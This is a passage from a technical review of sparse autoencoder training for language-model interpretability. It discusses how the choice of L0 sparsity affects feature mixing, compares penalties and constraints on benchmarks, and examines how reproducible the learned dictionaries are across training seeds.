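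The two are hard to tell apart when L0 is very low. In the earlier example with two features, feature 2 never occurs alone. The proof fixes the second latent at feature 2, where it is never needed. If that latent's direction can change, it can point halfway between the features and reconstruct every input that contains both, while the first latent stays at feature 1. The error is then zero with one active latent per input. The second latent now contains both features, and the first is off when both are present, as in absorption.

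*Feature splitting*, in which one feature splits across several latents, also depends on sparsity. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting and absorption in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, using features for the first letter of a word. Sparser SAEs had more of both, and wider SAEs also had more absorption. Widening a dictionary to reduce hedging can therefore make absorption worse, while raising an L0 that is too low should reduce both absorption and mixing.

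Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and calculating how far the existing directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. Hedging was far higher in narrow SAEs and was still present at the greatest width they tried, 65,536 latents. Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 made little difference by comparison, although very low values seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs. The test may understate the effect of L0, because it detects only mixing that extra latents can remove. If two features already have latents and mix because L0 is too low, adding 64 more would not necessarily separate them.

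The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature model. Such an SAE should learn the 25 most common features, which together have a true L0 of 7.6. The cleanest dictionaries had an L0 close to 7.6, but even these contained some of the other 25 features.

### Damage from a temporary drop in L0

Setting L0 wrong for only part of training can also do harm. In toy models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs that started with too high an L0 recovered once it was lowered to the true value, but those that started with too low an L0 could stay in poor solutions permanently, even after it was raised to the true value.

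A trainer should therefore want a controller that keeps L0 from swinging below the target, because such a swing might do harm, while a temporary excess does not. Plain integral control produces these swings, and in the frictionless spring model L0 would fall as far below the target as it had been above it. If the target is the true L0, the swing takes the SAE into the range where mixing begins, and the damage may remain after the controller has settled.

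Several existing methods reduce this risk. Anthropic's rising λ brings L0 down gradually from a high starting value. The squared penalty in Gemma Scope 2 also starts weak, and it leaves L0 slightly above the target. The controller in *SynthSAEBench* almost stops raising λ while L0 is falling towards the target. With BatchTopK, starting with a large $k$ and lowering it could give similar protection.

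The evidence for lasting damage comes from toy models, and the size of the damage in a language model is unknown. The evidence is still a reason to use proportional and derivative terms in SAE training, which would serve no purpose if only the final L0 mattered.

### What this means for penalties and constraints

The toy results show a risk of using constraints. If the target is below the true L0, a method that reaches it more reliably is also more likely to mix features, and the mistake can't be detected from the loss.

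A penalty lets L0 vary, and in one experiment it settled near the correct value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the 50-feature model with Anthropic's recipe and a range of fixed coefficients λ. L0 stayed near its true value of 11 over a wide range of λ instead of falling steadily as λ rose. Someone who knew nothing about the data could therefore have chosen λ without much care and still learned the right features.

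A simple case suggests why L0 plateaus. With perpendicular features and an L0 penalty with coefficient λ, keeping a latent of value $m$ lowers the loss if $m^2$ exceeds λ. Suppose that features have a strength of at least 0.7 when present and 0 when absent. Because no feature has a strength between 0 and 0.7, any λ between 0 and 0.49 keeps exactly the features that are present, and L0 stays constant over that range.

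In a language model, that gap may be narrow or missing. Features can be present weakly, and overlapping directions give latents small positive values even when their features are absent. Each increase in λ would then remove a few more latents, and L0 would fall smoothly.

There is little evidence of a plateau in language models. Bussmann and colleagues report results for JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small at three coefficients, which show no flat stretch between L0s of 16 and 64. The researcher who tried both JumpReLU recipes did not describe one either. There could still be a plateau at a higher L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that something similar happens to individual latents in Gemma 2 2B, whose JumpReLU thresholds can each settle near a suitable value. They suspect this is why JumpReLU SAEs tolerate a high L0 better than BatchTopK SAEs do.

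A penalty can also discourage some mixing directly. In the single-latent experiments with positively correlated features, the latent was mixed at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but clean at 0.1. A latent that contains some of feature 2 also fires on inputs where feature 2 occurs alone, and the penalty on this extra activity raises the loss. A stronger penalty did not help when feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, or when the two were anti-correlated, because mixing causes no extra firing in those cases. A fixed penalty also does not prevent mixing if λ is so high that L0 ends up well below the true value.

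The two approaches could be combined by training with a penalty at several values of λ, looking for a range in which L0 barely changes, and then using that L0 as the target of a constraint. This works only if such a range exists.

### Estimating the true L0 from the dictionary

Reconstruction error cannot reveal the right L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. Their measure, *decoder pairwise cosine similarity* or $c_{dec}$, is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of latent directions:

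$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(w_i, w_j)\big|$$

Here $h$ is the number of latents and $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. If the features are perpendicular and each latent matches one of them, every cosine is zero. If two latents both contain 0.3 of some third feature, their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Absolute values make negative components count as well. The best L0 should therefore be the one at which $c_{dec}$ is lowest.

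In the 50-feature model, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features in 40 dimensions, which forces them to overlap. For the SAEs with 25 latents, the minimum was at the correct L0 of 7.6.

Overlap between directions makes the signal weaker, though. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.025. A shared feature would have to make up about 0.16 of each latent to produce that much similarity on its own, so slight mixing could be hard to detect in a real model. Features with similar directions would also raise $c_{dec}$, even in a perfect dictionary.

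Finding the minimum requires training a series of SAEs with different values of L0. To avoid this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso devised a search that changes L0 during a single run:

1. Start with an L0 that is too high.
2. Every 100 training steps, divide the latest change in $c_{dec}$ by the latest change in L0. This estimates the slope of $c_{dec}$. Averaging $c_{dec}$ over 10 steps reduces the noise.
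3. Shift the estimate by 10% of its size, in order to favour a lower L0 where the curve is nearly flat.
4. Give the result to the Adam optimiser, which adjusts L0 as if it were another weight.

(As printed, the formula for the third step subtracts the 10% from the slope, which in ordinary gradient descent would favour a *higher* L0. The sign may be a slip.)

The search has to approach the right L0 from above because too low an L0 can do permanent damage. But $c_{dec}$ is nearly flat just above the right value and responds to a change in L0 only after many steps, so the search can easily go too low. The search worked very well in toy models, but on language models it needed so much tuning of its settings that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider its usefulness limited. For now, using $c_{dec}$ requires training the series of SAEs.

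### Evidence from language models

For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used a related measure that compares the latents' directions with activations instead of with each other. It takes the dot product of each activation with every latent's direction, ranks the results, and uses the value about halfway down the list. If the latents don't mix features, a latent ranked that low represents a feature absent from the activation, so the value should be close to zero, and mixing raises it.

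They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens each, at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3.2 1B, with three seeds for each L0. As an independent check, they used a benchmark of more than 100 *sparse probing* tasks, in which a simple classifier has to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from only a few latents.

In both models, the mixing measure rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing also worked best near 200. The Llama curve had a clear minimum there. The Gemma curve was almost flat above 200 and had its lowest point somewhere in that range, so the bend in the curve was a better guide to the right L0 than the minimum. At a deeper layer of Gemma, the curve for BatchTopK SAEs had a minimum between 200 and 250.

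Most public SAEs are much sparser. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most SAEs listed both on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, and in the software library SAELens have an L0 below 100. The L0 targets for the single-layer SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 are also below 200, although those SAEs are for a newer family of models. If the estimate holds in general, much of the published work on SAE latents used dictionaries whose latents mix features. However, the estimate comes from a few layers of two small models at one dictionary width, and the right L0 changes with the width. It is much stronger evidence that an L0 of 10 or 20 is too low for Gemma 2 2B than that 200 is right for any other model.

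There may also be no single right L0. In Gemma, more of the projections were close to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but there was also a separate group of large ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and still too low for others. They acknowledge that they assumed features are linear, examined only a few layers, and used only BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. They also say the mixing measure is imperfect, because it is not always high when L0 is too high.

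Agreement with sparse probing is the best evidence that 200 is meaningful, so it matters which qualities of an SAE improve probing results. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this on 35 SAEs trained on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*. The quality measures included how closely the latents' directions match the true features, and F1, which here shows how accurately each latent fires when its feature is present. On tasks that combined several features, the accuracy of 16-latent probes had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.87 with the match in directions, but only about 0.5 with F1. Chanin explains that a probe can set its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires too often doesn't lower the probe's accuracy.

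The two measures of quality also differ in which L0 is best. The match in directions stays high as L0 rises, while F1 in most designs reaches a clear peak and then falls. A higher L0 makes latents miss their features less often but fire more often when those features are absent. Researchers who use active latents to identify which concepts are present may therefore need a lower L0 than the one at which probing performs best.

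*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results consistent with this. It measures how closely learned directions match the true ones on the same artificial data, whose true L0 is 34.

| Design | Match at $k$ = 20 | Match at $k$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

A Matryoshka SAE also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. All four designs did better at an L0 of 100, almost three times the true value, than at 20, which is only somewhat below it. This supports the claim that too low an L0 is worse than too high, at least for directions. It fits less well with the simpler rule from the 50-feature model, that a dictionary gets worse the further its L0 is from the true value.

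Even the most realistic synthetic data don't give an exact target for L0. In *SynthSAEBench*, an L0 of about 25 suited most SAEs with 4,096 latents. This is below the true L0 of 34, as expected, because the data have 16,384 features and most of them have no latent. The best SAE at any L0 reached an F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.97. Choosing a better L0 removes one cause of mixed features, but hedging, absorption and overlapping directions remain.

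## Whether the method of control matters when sparsity is equal

Only a comparison at equal L0 can show whether the method of controlling sparsity matters. SAEs trained by different methods usually differ in L0, and L0 alone can change the features they learn. Suppose an SAE trained with a fixed penalty ends at an L0 of 40, while one trained with a controller ends at 80 and learns a better dictionary. The improvement may come entirely from the higher L0, which a smaller fixed λ could also have produced.

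There is a theoretical reason to expect the method of control to matter little when the architecture and the penalty stay the same. Once a controller settles, λ stops changing, and the gradient on the weights is the same as in a run that had this λ from the start. Both runs can therefore converge to the same dictionaries, except for solutions that no fixed penalty selects, which are probably rare in SAEs. But there are many such dictionaries, and the two runs may reach different ones, especially if the controller lets L0 fall too low early in training.

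### A benchmark with known features

*SynthSAEBench* lets researchers compare designs at equal L0 on artificial activations. The data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and a feature's largest cosine similarity with any other feature averages about 0.15. The most common features have a base rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. Most of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees, which extend three generations below the root, with four children per parent. A child can be present only when its parent is, and siblings never occur together. Features across the data also have weaker, random correlations with each other.

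The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have far fewer latents than there are features. The benchmark's designers trained each design on 200 million activations at L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds per L0. Three of the designs matter here:

| | L1 | JumpReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | A threshold for each latent | Keeps the largest activations in the batch |
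| Sparsity term in the loss | L1 | L0 | None |
| What sets L0 | Controller, after a third of training | Controller, from the first step | $k$ |
| Protection against dead latents | Slow rise of λ | Tuned starting values | Extra loss term |

### How to score a dictionary

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures how closely the latents' directions match the true ones. It pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total absolute cosine, and averages the cosines of those pairs:

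$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |\cos(w_j, d_i)|$$

Here $h$ is the number of latents, $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $d_i$ that of feature $i$. Suppose that three latents have these cosines with three features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Latent B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Latents A and B both resemble feature 1 most. If both could be matched to it, the average would be 0.9. One-to-one matching pairs B with feature 1 and A with feature 2, so the MCC is (0.6 + 1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.83. This lowers the score of a dictionary that represents one feature twice and another poorly. On the benchmark's data, random directions would score about 0.15.

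The *F1 score* measures whether latents fire at the right times. Each latent counts as a detector of the feature closest to its direction. If that feature is present on 100 inputs and the latent fires on 120, including 90 of the 100, its precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.9. F1 combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

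which gives 0.82. The benchmark uses the average over all latents.

### Results at equal L0

At L0s of 20 and 25, JumpReLU and BatchTopK had almost identical F1 scores in *SynthSAEBench*, and their MCC and reconstruction were very close. Most of these results appear only as graphs. Chanin trained a related set of 35 SAEs on the same data, covering five designs and the same range of L0. Their MCC ran from 0.56 to 0.79, so designs can score differently on this measure.

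One would expect BatchTopK and JumpReLU to nearly tie, because BatchTopK implies a single λ for the whole batch, much like JumpReLU's L0 penalty. At equal L0, the two should keep nearly the same latents if the latents' directions overlap little.

L1 SAEs were usually weaker, and they did poorly on every measure when the data had deeper family trees. The controller is unlikely to be the reason, because the JumpReLU SAEs used the same one. Shrinkage is a more plausible cause, although the L1 SAEs also had a different activation function and a different schedule for λ. In this benchmark, whether the penalty applies to the size of activations or the number of active latents seems to matter more than whether sparsity is set by a controller or a budget.

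The one exception came when the benchmark's designers varied how much a feature's strength differs between occurrences, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 10 while the mean stayed between 4 and 5. All SAEs had an L0 of 25. As the spread grew, MCC rose and F1 fell for every design, and at the high end L1 SAEs had the best MCC. The designers say they do not know why. Subtracting a constant distorts very strong activations proportionally less, which could reduce the L1 SAEs' disadvantage but would not by itself put them ahead.

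The fall in F1 may be partly an artefact of the data. At a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the strengths drawn are negative, and the data generator sets them to zero. If these zeros still count as occurrences of a feature, as the printed definition implies, even a perfect SAE would miss them, and its F1 could not exceed about 0.8.

The near-tie is also poor evidence about the method of control, because the gap depends so much on L0 and on how the SAEs were trained or scored. In the scores from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* in the previous section, JumpReLU was well ahead of BatchTopK at an L0 of 20 but barely ahead at 100. BatchTopK's score at 20 was also far below the lowest in Chanin's set, so the two groups probably trained or scored their SAEs differently.

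### A budget per input or per batch

TopK and BatchTopK make a cleaner comparison because they can share the same encoder, decoder and reconstruction loss, and differ only in how they apply the limit on active latents.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested both on simpler artificial data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features per input. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 and JumpReLU also recovered almost none. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, although all of them explained 71% of the variance.

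The paper's explanation is that a strict limit on every input leaves training less room to find alternative representations. The result is surprising because a theorem by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso predicts that TopK will mix features whenever some inputs have more than $k$ features. Here the number of features per input had a standard deviation of about 4.5, so many inputs had more than 20. Any mixing was evidently too slight to bring the cosines below 0.8.

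*Sanity Checks* attributes TopK's advantage to the simple data, because on the language model Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with parts frozen at random values did about as well on standard tests as fully trained ones. But the paper's main finding is that these tests cannot reliably distinguish learned directions from random ones, so the similar scores do not show that the advantage disappears. TopK also matched the true directions most closely on the more realistic data of *SynthSAEBench*.

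Both designs are constraints, so this comparison gives no direct evidence about penalties. It is still the clearest sign that how sparsity is enforced can affect the features at equal L0.

### Ties on language models are weak evidence

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also compares BatchTopK and JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160 with three seeds each. The table's last column shows BatchTopK SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

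| Measure | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | BatchTopK, directions nearly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.785 ± 0.001 |
| Probing with 1 latent | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.704 ± 0.031 | 0.659 ± 0.035 |
| Probing with 5 latents | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.843 ± 0.027 | 0.723 ± 0.031 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.722 ± 0.046 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |

Causal editing tests whether changing the latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. SAEs with nearly random directions scored as well as the others on this test, so two dictionaries could get the same score and still differ greatly.

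Probing also does not test the dictionary directly, because probes use only the latents' activations. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that every latent had some other latent's direction, probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857. The equal probing scores in the table therefore show only that the two encoders are about equally informative.

### Where JumpReLU and BatchTopK part

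Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the same two designs on the same layer over a much wider range of L0, up to about 3,000, training each SAE on a billion tokens. The designs behaved alike at low L0. At high L0, JumpReLU was much better at probing with 16 latents, relative to the narrow range of F1 scores in the comparison (roughly 0.78 to 0.84). Its latents' directions were also less similar to one another than those of BatchTopK. Average similarity was lowest at an L0 of 250 to 300 for JumpReLU and about 200 for BatchTopK.

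Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds cause this gap. To see how they could, suppose that one latent's feature has a strength of at least 1 when present, and that overlap with other features produces false signals of up to 0.5 when it is absent. A second latent's feature has a strength of at least 5 when present, and its false signals reach 2.

| Cutoff | First latent | Second latent |
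|---|---|---|
| 0.75 for both | Correct | Fires on false signals |
| 3 for both | Misses strengths from 1 to 3 | Correct |
| 0.75 and 3 | Correct | Correct |

No shared cutoff works for both latents, because the first needs a cutoff below 1 and the second needs one above 2. At a shared cutoff of 1.5, the first latent fires too rarely and the second too often, so the same L0 is too low for the first and too high for the second. This may happen in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 750.

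BatchTopK does have a partial substitute for separate thresholds. A latent with encoder direction $w_i$ and bias $b_i$ passes a shared cutoff τ when

$$w_i \cdot x > \tau - b_i$$

so the bias can give each latent its own effective cutoff. With τ at 3, a bias of 2.25 lets the first latent fire at signals above 0.75. But the bias is also part of the output, so a feature of strength 1 would give an activation of 3.25. JumpReLU can move the cutoff without changing the size.

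The trained SAEs fit this account. Encoder biases varied much more between latents in BatchTopK than in JumpReLU. The JumpReLU thresholds varied more as L0 rose, which would help if latents need different cutoffs. The average threshold also rose, although a higher threshold on its own makes a latent fire less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the higher thresholds offset rising encoder biases.

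A few wrong cutoffs are unlikely to explain the whole gap in probing, because probes can still work well when latents fire too often. BatchTopK's directions may therefore be worse too, as their greater similarity suggests. Probing with 16 latents is a fairly unstable way to rank SAEs, however. When Chanin later used it to compare four variants of a single design, a different variant scored best for each of three training seeds.

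This comparison is between a fixed penalty and a constraint, because the JumpReLU SAEs used a range of fixed λ values and no controller. But the designs also differed in activation function, treatment of dead latents and learning rate, and only JumpReLU's thresholds received a gradient. A JumpReLU SAE would still have a separate threshold for each latent if a controller held it at the same L0. If the thresholds explain the gap, then the gap comes from the activation functions and has little to do with penalties or constraints.

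The near-tie in *SynthSAEBench* is consistent with the gap. The highest L0 there was 45, less than twice the L0 of about 25 that suited most SAEs, whereas an L0 of 750 on Gemma is more than three times the estimated best value.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained one SAE architecture to the same final L0 both with a fixed λ and with a controller. Yin and colleagues come fairly close, having trained their Rational SAE with both an ordinary L1 penalty and the squared penalty around a target L0. No L1 coefficient improved on the original SAE's trade-off between L0 and error, whereas the target penalty reduced the error. But the target penalty also acts on the number of active features rather than the size of their activations, so the absence of shrinkage could explain the improvement.

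Joshi and colleagues suggest that using a constraint instead of tuning a penalty helps reduce shrinkage. But an L1 constraint introduces the same L1 term as a penalty, so any reduction would have to come from another part of their method, such as normalising the latents.

Pruning research has compared penalties and constraints on the same networks, and Gallego-Posada and colleagues usually found similar errors at similar densities. But one of the adaptive runs by Aloradi and colleagues had smaller weights, which suggests that the course of training can affect a network even when the final sparsity is the same. Whether it affects an SAE's features is still unknown.

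Testing this on *SynthSAEBench* would take little compute. A researcher could train a JumpReLU SAE with the controller, note the value at which λ settles, and train again from the same seed with λ fixed at that value. If the two L0s differ, the researcher could adjust the fixed λ and retrain until they match. Each run takes 15 to 20 minutes on an Nvidia H100 chip. Comparing the two methods at seven levels of L0, with five seeds each, would take 70 runs, or about a day of computing, plus the runs needed to adjust λ.

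A language model would be a harder test, because noise tends to hide small differences. In Chanin's comparison of four variants, the variants differed by more than chance would explain on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

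## Whether dictionaries from different runs can be compared

"Comparable" can mean three things for SAEs. It can mean that two SAEs have the same L0, so that a difference between them does not simply reflect sparsity. It can mean that a second run with a new seed produces the same latents. It can also mean that a setting such as λ = 0.01 or *k* = 50 has the same meaning in another layer or model.

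A sparsity constraint guarantees only that runs have equal L0, exactly with a hard budget and approximately with a controller that has settled. It also helps settings carry over between runs because, unlike λ, a count of latents does not depend on the scale of the activations. It does not guarantee that the same latents will reappear, because it limits how many are active without fixing their directions.

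### How many latents reappear under a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one layer of neurons in Pythia-160M, varying only the starting weights. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one run may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore matched latents between runs one to one by cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

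Only 42% of the latents passed this test. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Many of the latents that failed were still interpretable. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic explanation of it scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only about 0.1 and responded to something unrelated.

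Training more SAEs only slowly reduces the share of latents that have no counterpart in another run. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. The overlap between runs fell as the number of latents or *k* increased, and rose with longer training.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found an even stronger effect of *k*. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M at each of three values of *k*, and matched latents across runs by decoder direction alone. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents had a counterpart in both of the other runs at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256. At the highest *k*, 69% of latents were dead, but only about 16% of the live ones reappeared in both other runs. Each SAE was compared only with others trained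 at the same *k*, so equal sparsity does not ensure that two runs learn the same dictionary.

### L1 and TopK at similar sparsity

Paulo and Belrose also found that, on GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. This is evidence against the simple claim that constraints make dictionaries more comparable, since the TopK SAEs are the constrained ones.

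In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) took each latent in one SAE and counted how many independently seeded SAEs contained a match, meaning a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. The table gives results for SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2.

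| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
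| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At an L0 of just over 60, the L1 SAE had far more stable latents than the TopK SAE but reconstructed the activations less well. It is fairer to compare the L1 SAE with an L0 of 91 to the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32, because they explain nearly the same variance. In that comparison, 76% of the L1 latents were stable and 62% of the TopK latents were, although the L1 SAE needed almost three times as many active latents. When JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both explained 90.2% of the variance, 60% of JumpReLU latents were stable, compared with 50% of TopK latents, and their L0s differed only slightly.

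Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the hard limit is the main source of TopK's instability. But HierarchicalTopK's latents were much more stable even though it also imposes a hard limit, so the loss must matter as well.

These comparisons do not show whether a constraint itself reduces agreement, because the activation function and the loss change along with the method of controlling sparsity. If a controller adjusted λ to hold an L1 SAE at an L0 of 62, the SAE would probably be about as stable as one trained with a fixed λ. The evidence therefore counts against TopK and BatchTopK much more than against constraints in general.

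### A study with the opposite ranking

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic about agreement between runs, and about TopK. They measure agreement with the mean correlation coefficient from the previous section, which here is the average similarity of matched decoder directions in two learned dictionaries. They trained each Pythia-160M SAE with three seeds and each Gemma 2 2B SAE with two.

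| Design | Score, Pythia-160M | Score, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Pairs of SAEs can have the same average similarity but share different fractions of their latents, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the latents are shared. If four of an SAE's ten latents match at 0.95 and six at 0.65, the average is 0.77 and 40% pass a threshold of 0.7. If eight match at 0.95 and two at 0.05, the average is the same, but 80% pass. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, the average similarity of the best matches was 0.80, and 67% of latents had a counterpart in both other runs. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree, which lowers the share further.

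But the measure cannot explain the whole gap. In the SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents that had the same partner in both pairings and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average must have been below 0.72. Song and colleagues used half as many latents, which should raise agreement, and a different site in the model. They also reported the setting with the highest agreement for each design. For TopK on Pythia-160M, this was a *k* of 20, the lowest value they tried.

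The difference in training data should have made Song and colleagues' SAEs agree less, since they used 500 million tokens, a sixteenth as many as Paulo and Belrose. Too little training data can nearly eliminate agreement. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained TopK SAEs on only 1.5 million distinct tokens, reused many times. Only 1% to 4% of latents had a match in another seed's SAE where each was the other's closest and their similarity was at least 0.7. More data does not remove the problem entirely. In the main TopK setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

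Dead latents may explain why Song and colleagues rank L1 so low. Their L1 SAE had many latents that rarely or never fired, and a latent that never learns stays close to its random starting direction. If dead latents matched at about 0.1 and live ones at TopK's 0.82, a dead share of 48% would bring the average down to 0.47. Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, used an extra loss term to revive dead latents. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note that Paulo and Belrose themselves suggested that dead latents partly explain such conflicts.

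Song and colleagues also did not compare the designs at equal L0. Their results show that the dictionary of a well-chosen TopK SAE can be fairly reproducible and that a poorly used L1 dictionary is not. The other two studies are better evidence of how design affects reproducibility at equal sparsity.

### Why an L1 penalty could make dictionaries more stable

Song and colleagues support TopK with a theorem from dictionary learning, the older study of how to express data as sparse combinations of learned directions. The theorem requires that no two different codes with at most *k* active latents give the same reconstruction. If two dictionaries meet this condition and both reproduce a sufficiently varied set of inputs exactly, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their directions.

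An exact sparsity limit can therefore determine a dictionary in principle. The conditions are far from practice, however. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, the theorem guarantees a sufficient set of inputs of size

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

With 16,384 latents and a *k* of 20, that is about $10^{133}$ inputs. Real SAEs also never reconstruct their inputs exactly.

Most similar results for L1 assume that the data are sparse combinations of some true directions, and give conditions under which a learner recovers them. Gribonval and Schnass (2010) instead derived conditions that a locally optimal L1 dictionary must meet whatever the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) adapts their approach to the wide dictionaries and non-negative latents of SAEs, assuming that each input gets the best possible code instead of the one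 an encoder computes.

One of his conditions limits how two latents can relate. Let $z_2$ be the value of latent 2, $\bar z_2$ its average, and θ the angle between the two decoder directions. If latent 2 is sometimes off, then

$$-\cos\theta \quad\text{must lie within the range of}\quad \frac{z_2 - \bar z_2}{\bar z_2} \quad\text{on inputs where latent 1 is off}$$

Suppose latent 2 is sometimes off and sometimes at twice its average while latent 1 is off. The range then covers −1 to 1, so any angle is allowed. If instead latent 1 represents "dog" and latent 2 represents "labrador", latent 2 is off whenever latent 1 is off, so the range is the single value −1. The condition requires a cosine of 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal L1 dictionary therefore cannot keep both latents as they are, which is why splitting and absorption occur.

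These conditions rule out many dictionaries, but they are only necessary conditions and don't prove that just one remains. Dorrell also shows that the problem can be rewritten as a convex one if the dictionary is wide enough, so that every local optimum is as good as the best. For $N$ inputs, $N(N+1)/2$ latents are enough, which is 500,500 latents for a thousand inputs. One optimal solution in this limit gives every input its own latent. This result doesn't explain the stability of ordinary L1 SAEs.

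A simpler explanation is that a penalty breaks ties between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. For example, two features might have the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One dictionary has exactly these directions, and a second tilts each of them 10 degrees away from the other, to (0.98, −0.17) and (−0.17, 0.98). Both dictionaries can reconstruct every combination of the two features perfectly. The table shows how each represents the first feature alone at strength 1.

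| | True directions | Tilted directions |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 1, 0 | 1.05, 0.18 |
| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Error with both latents allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Error with only the larger latent | 0 | 0.03 |

With a *k* of 2, the TopK loss is the same for both dictionaries, so the starting weights can determine which one is learned. An L1 or L0 penalty favours the true directions. HierarchicalTopK does too, because its loss includes the error when only one latent is used. A larger *k* allows more such ties, which is consistent with the fall in overlap between runs as *k* rises.

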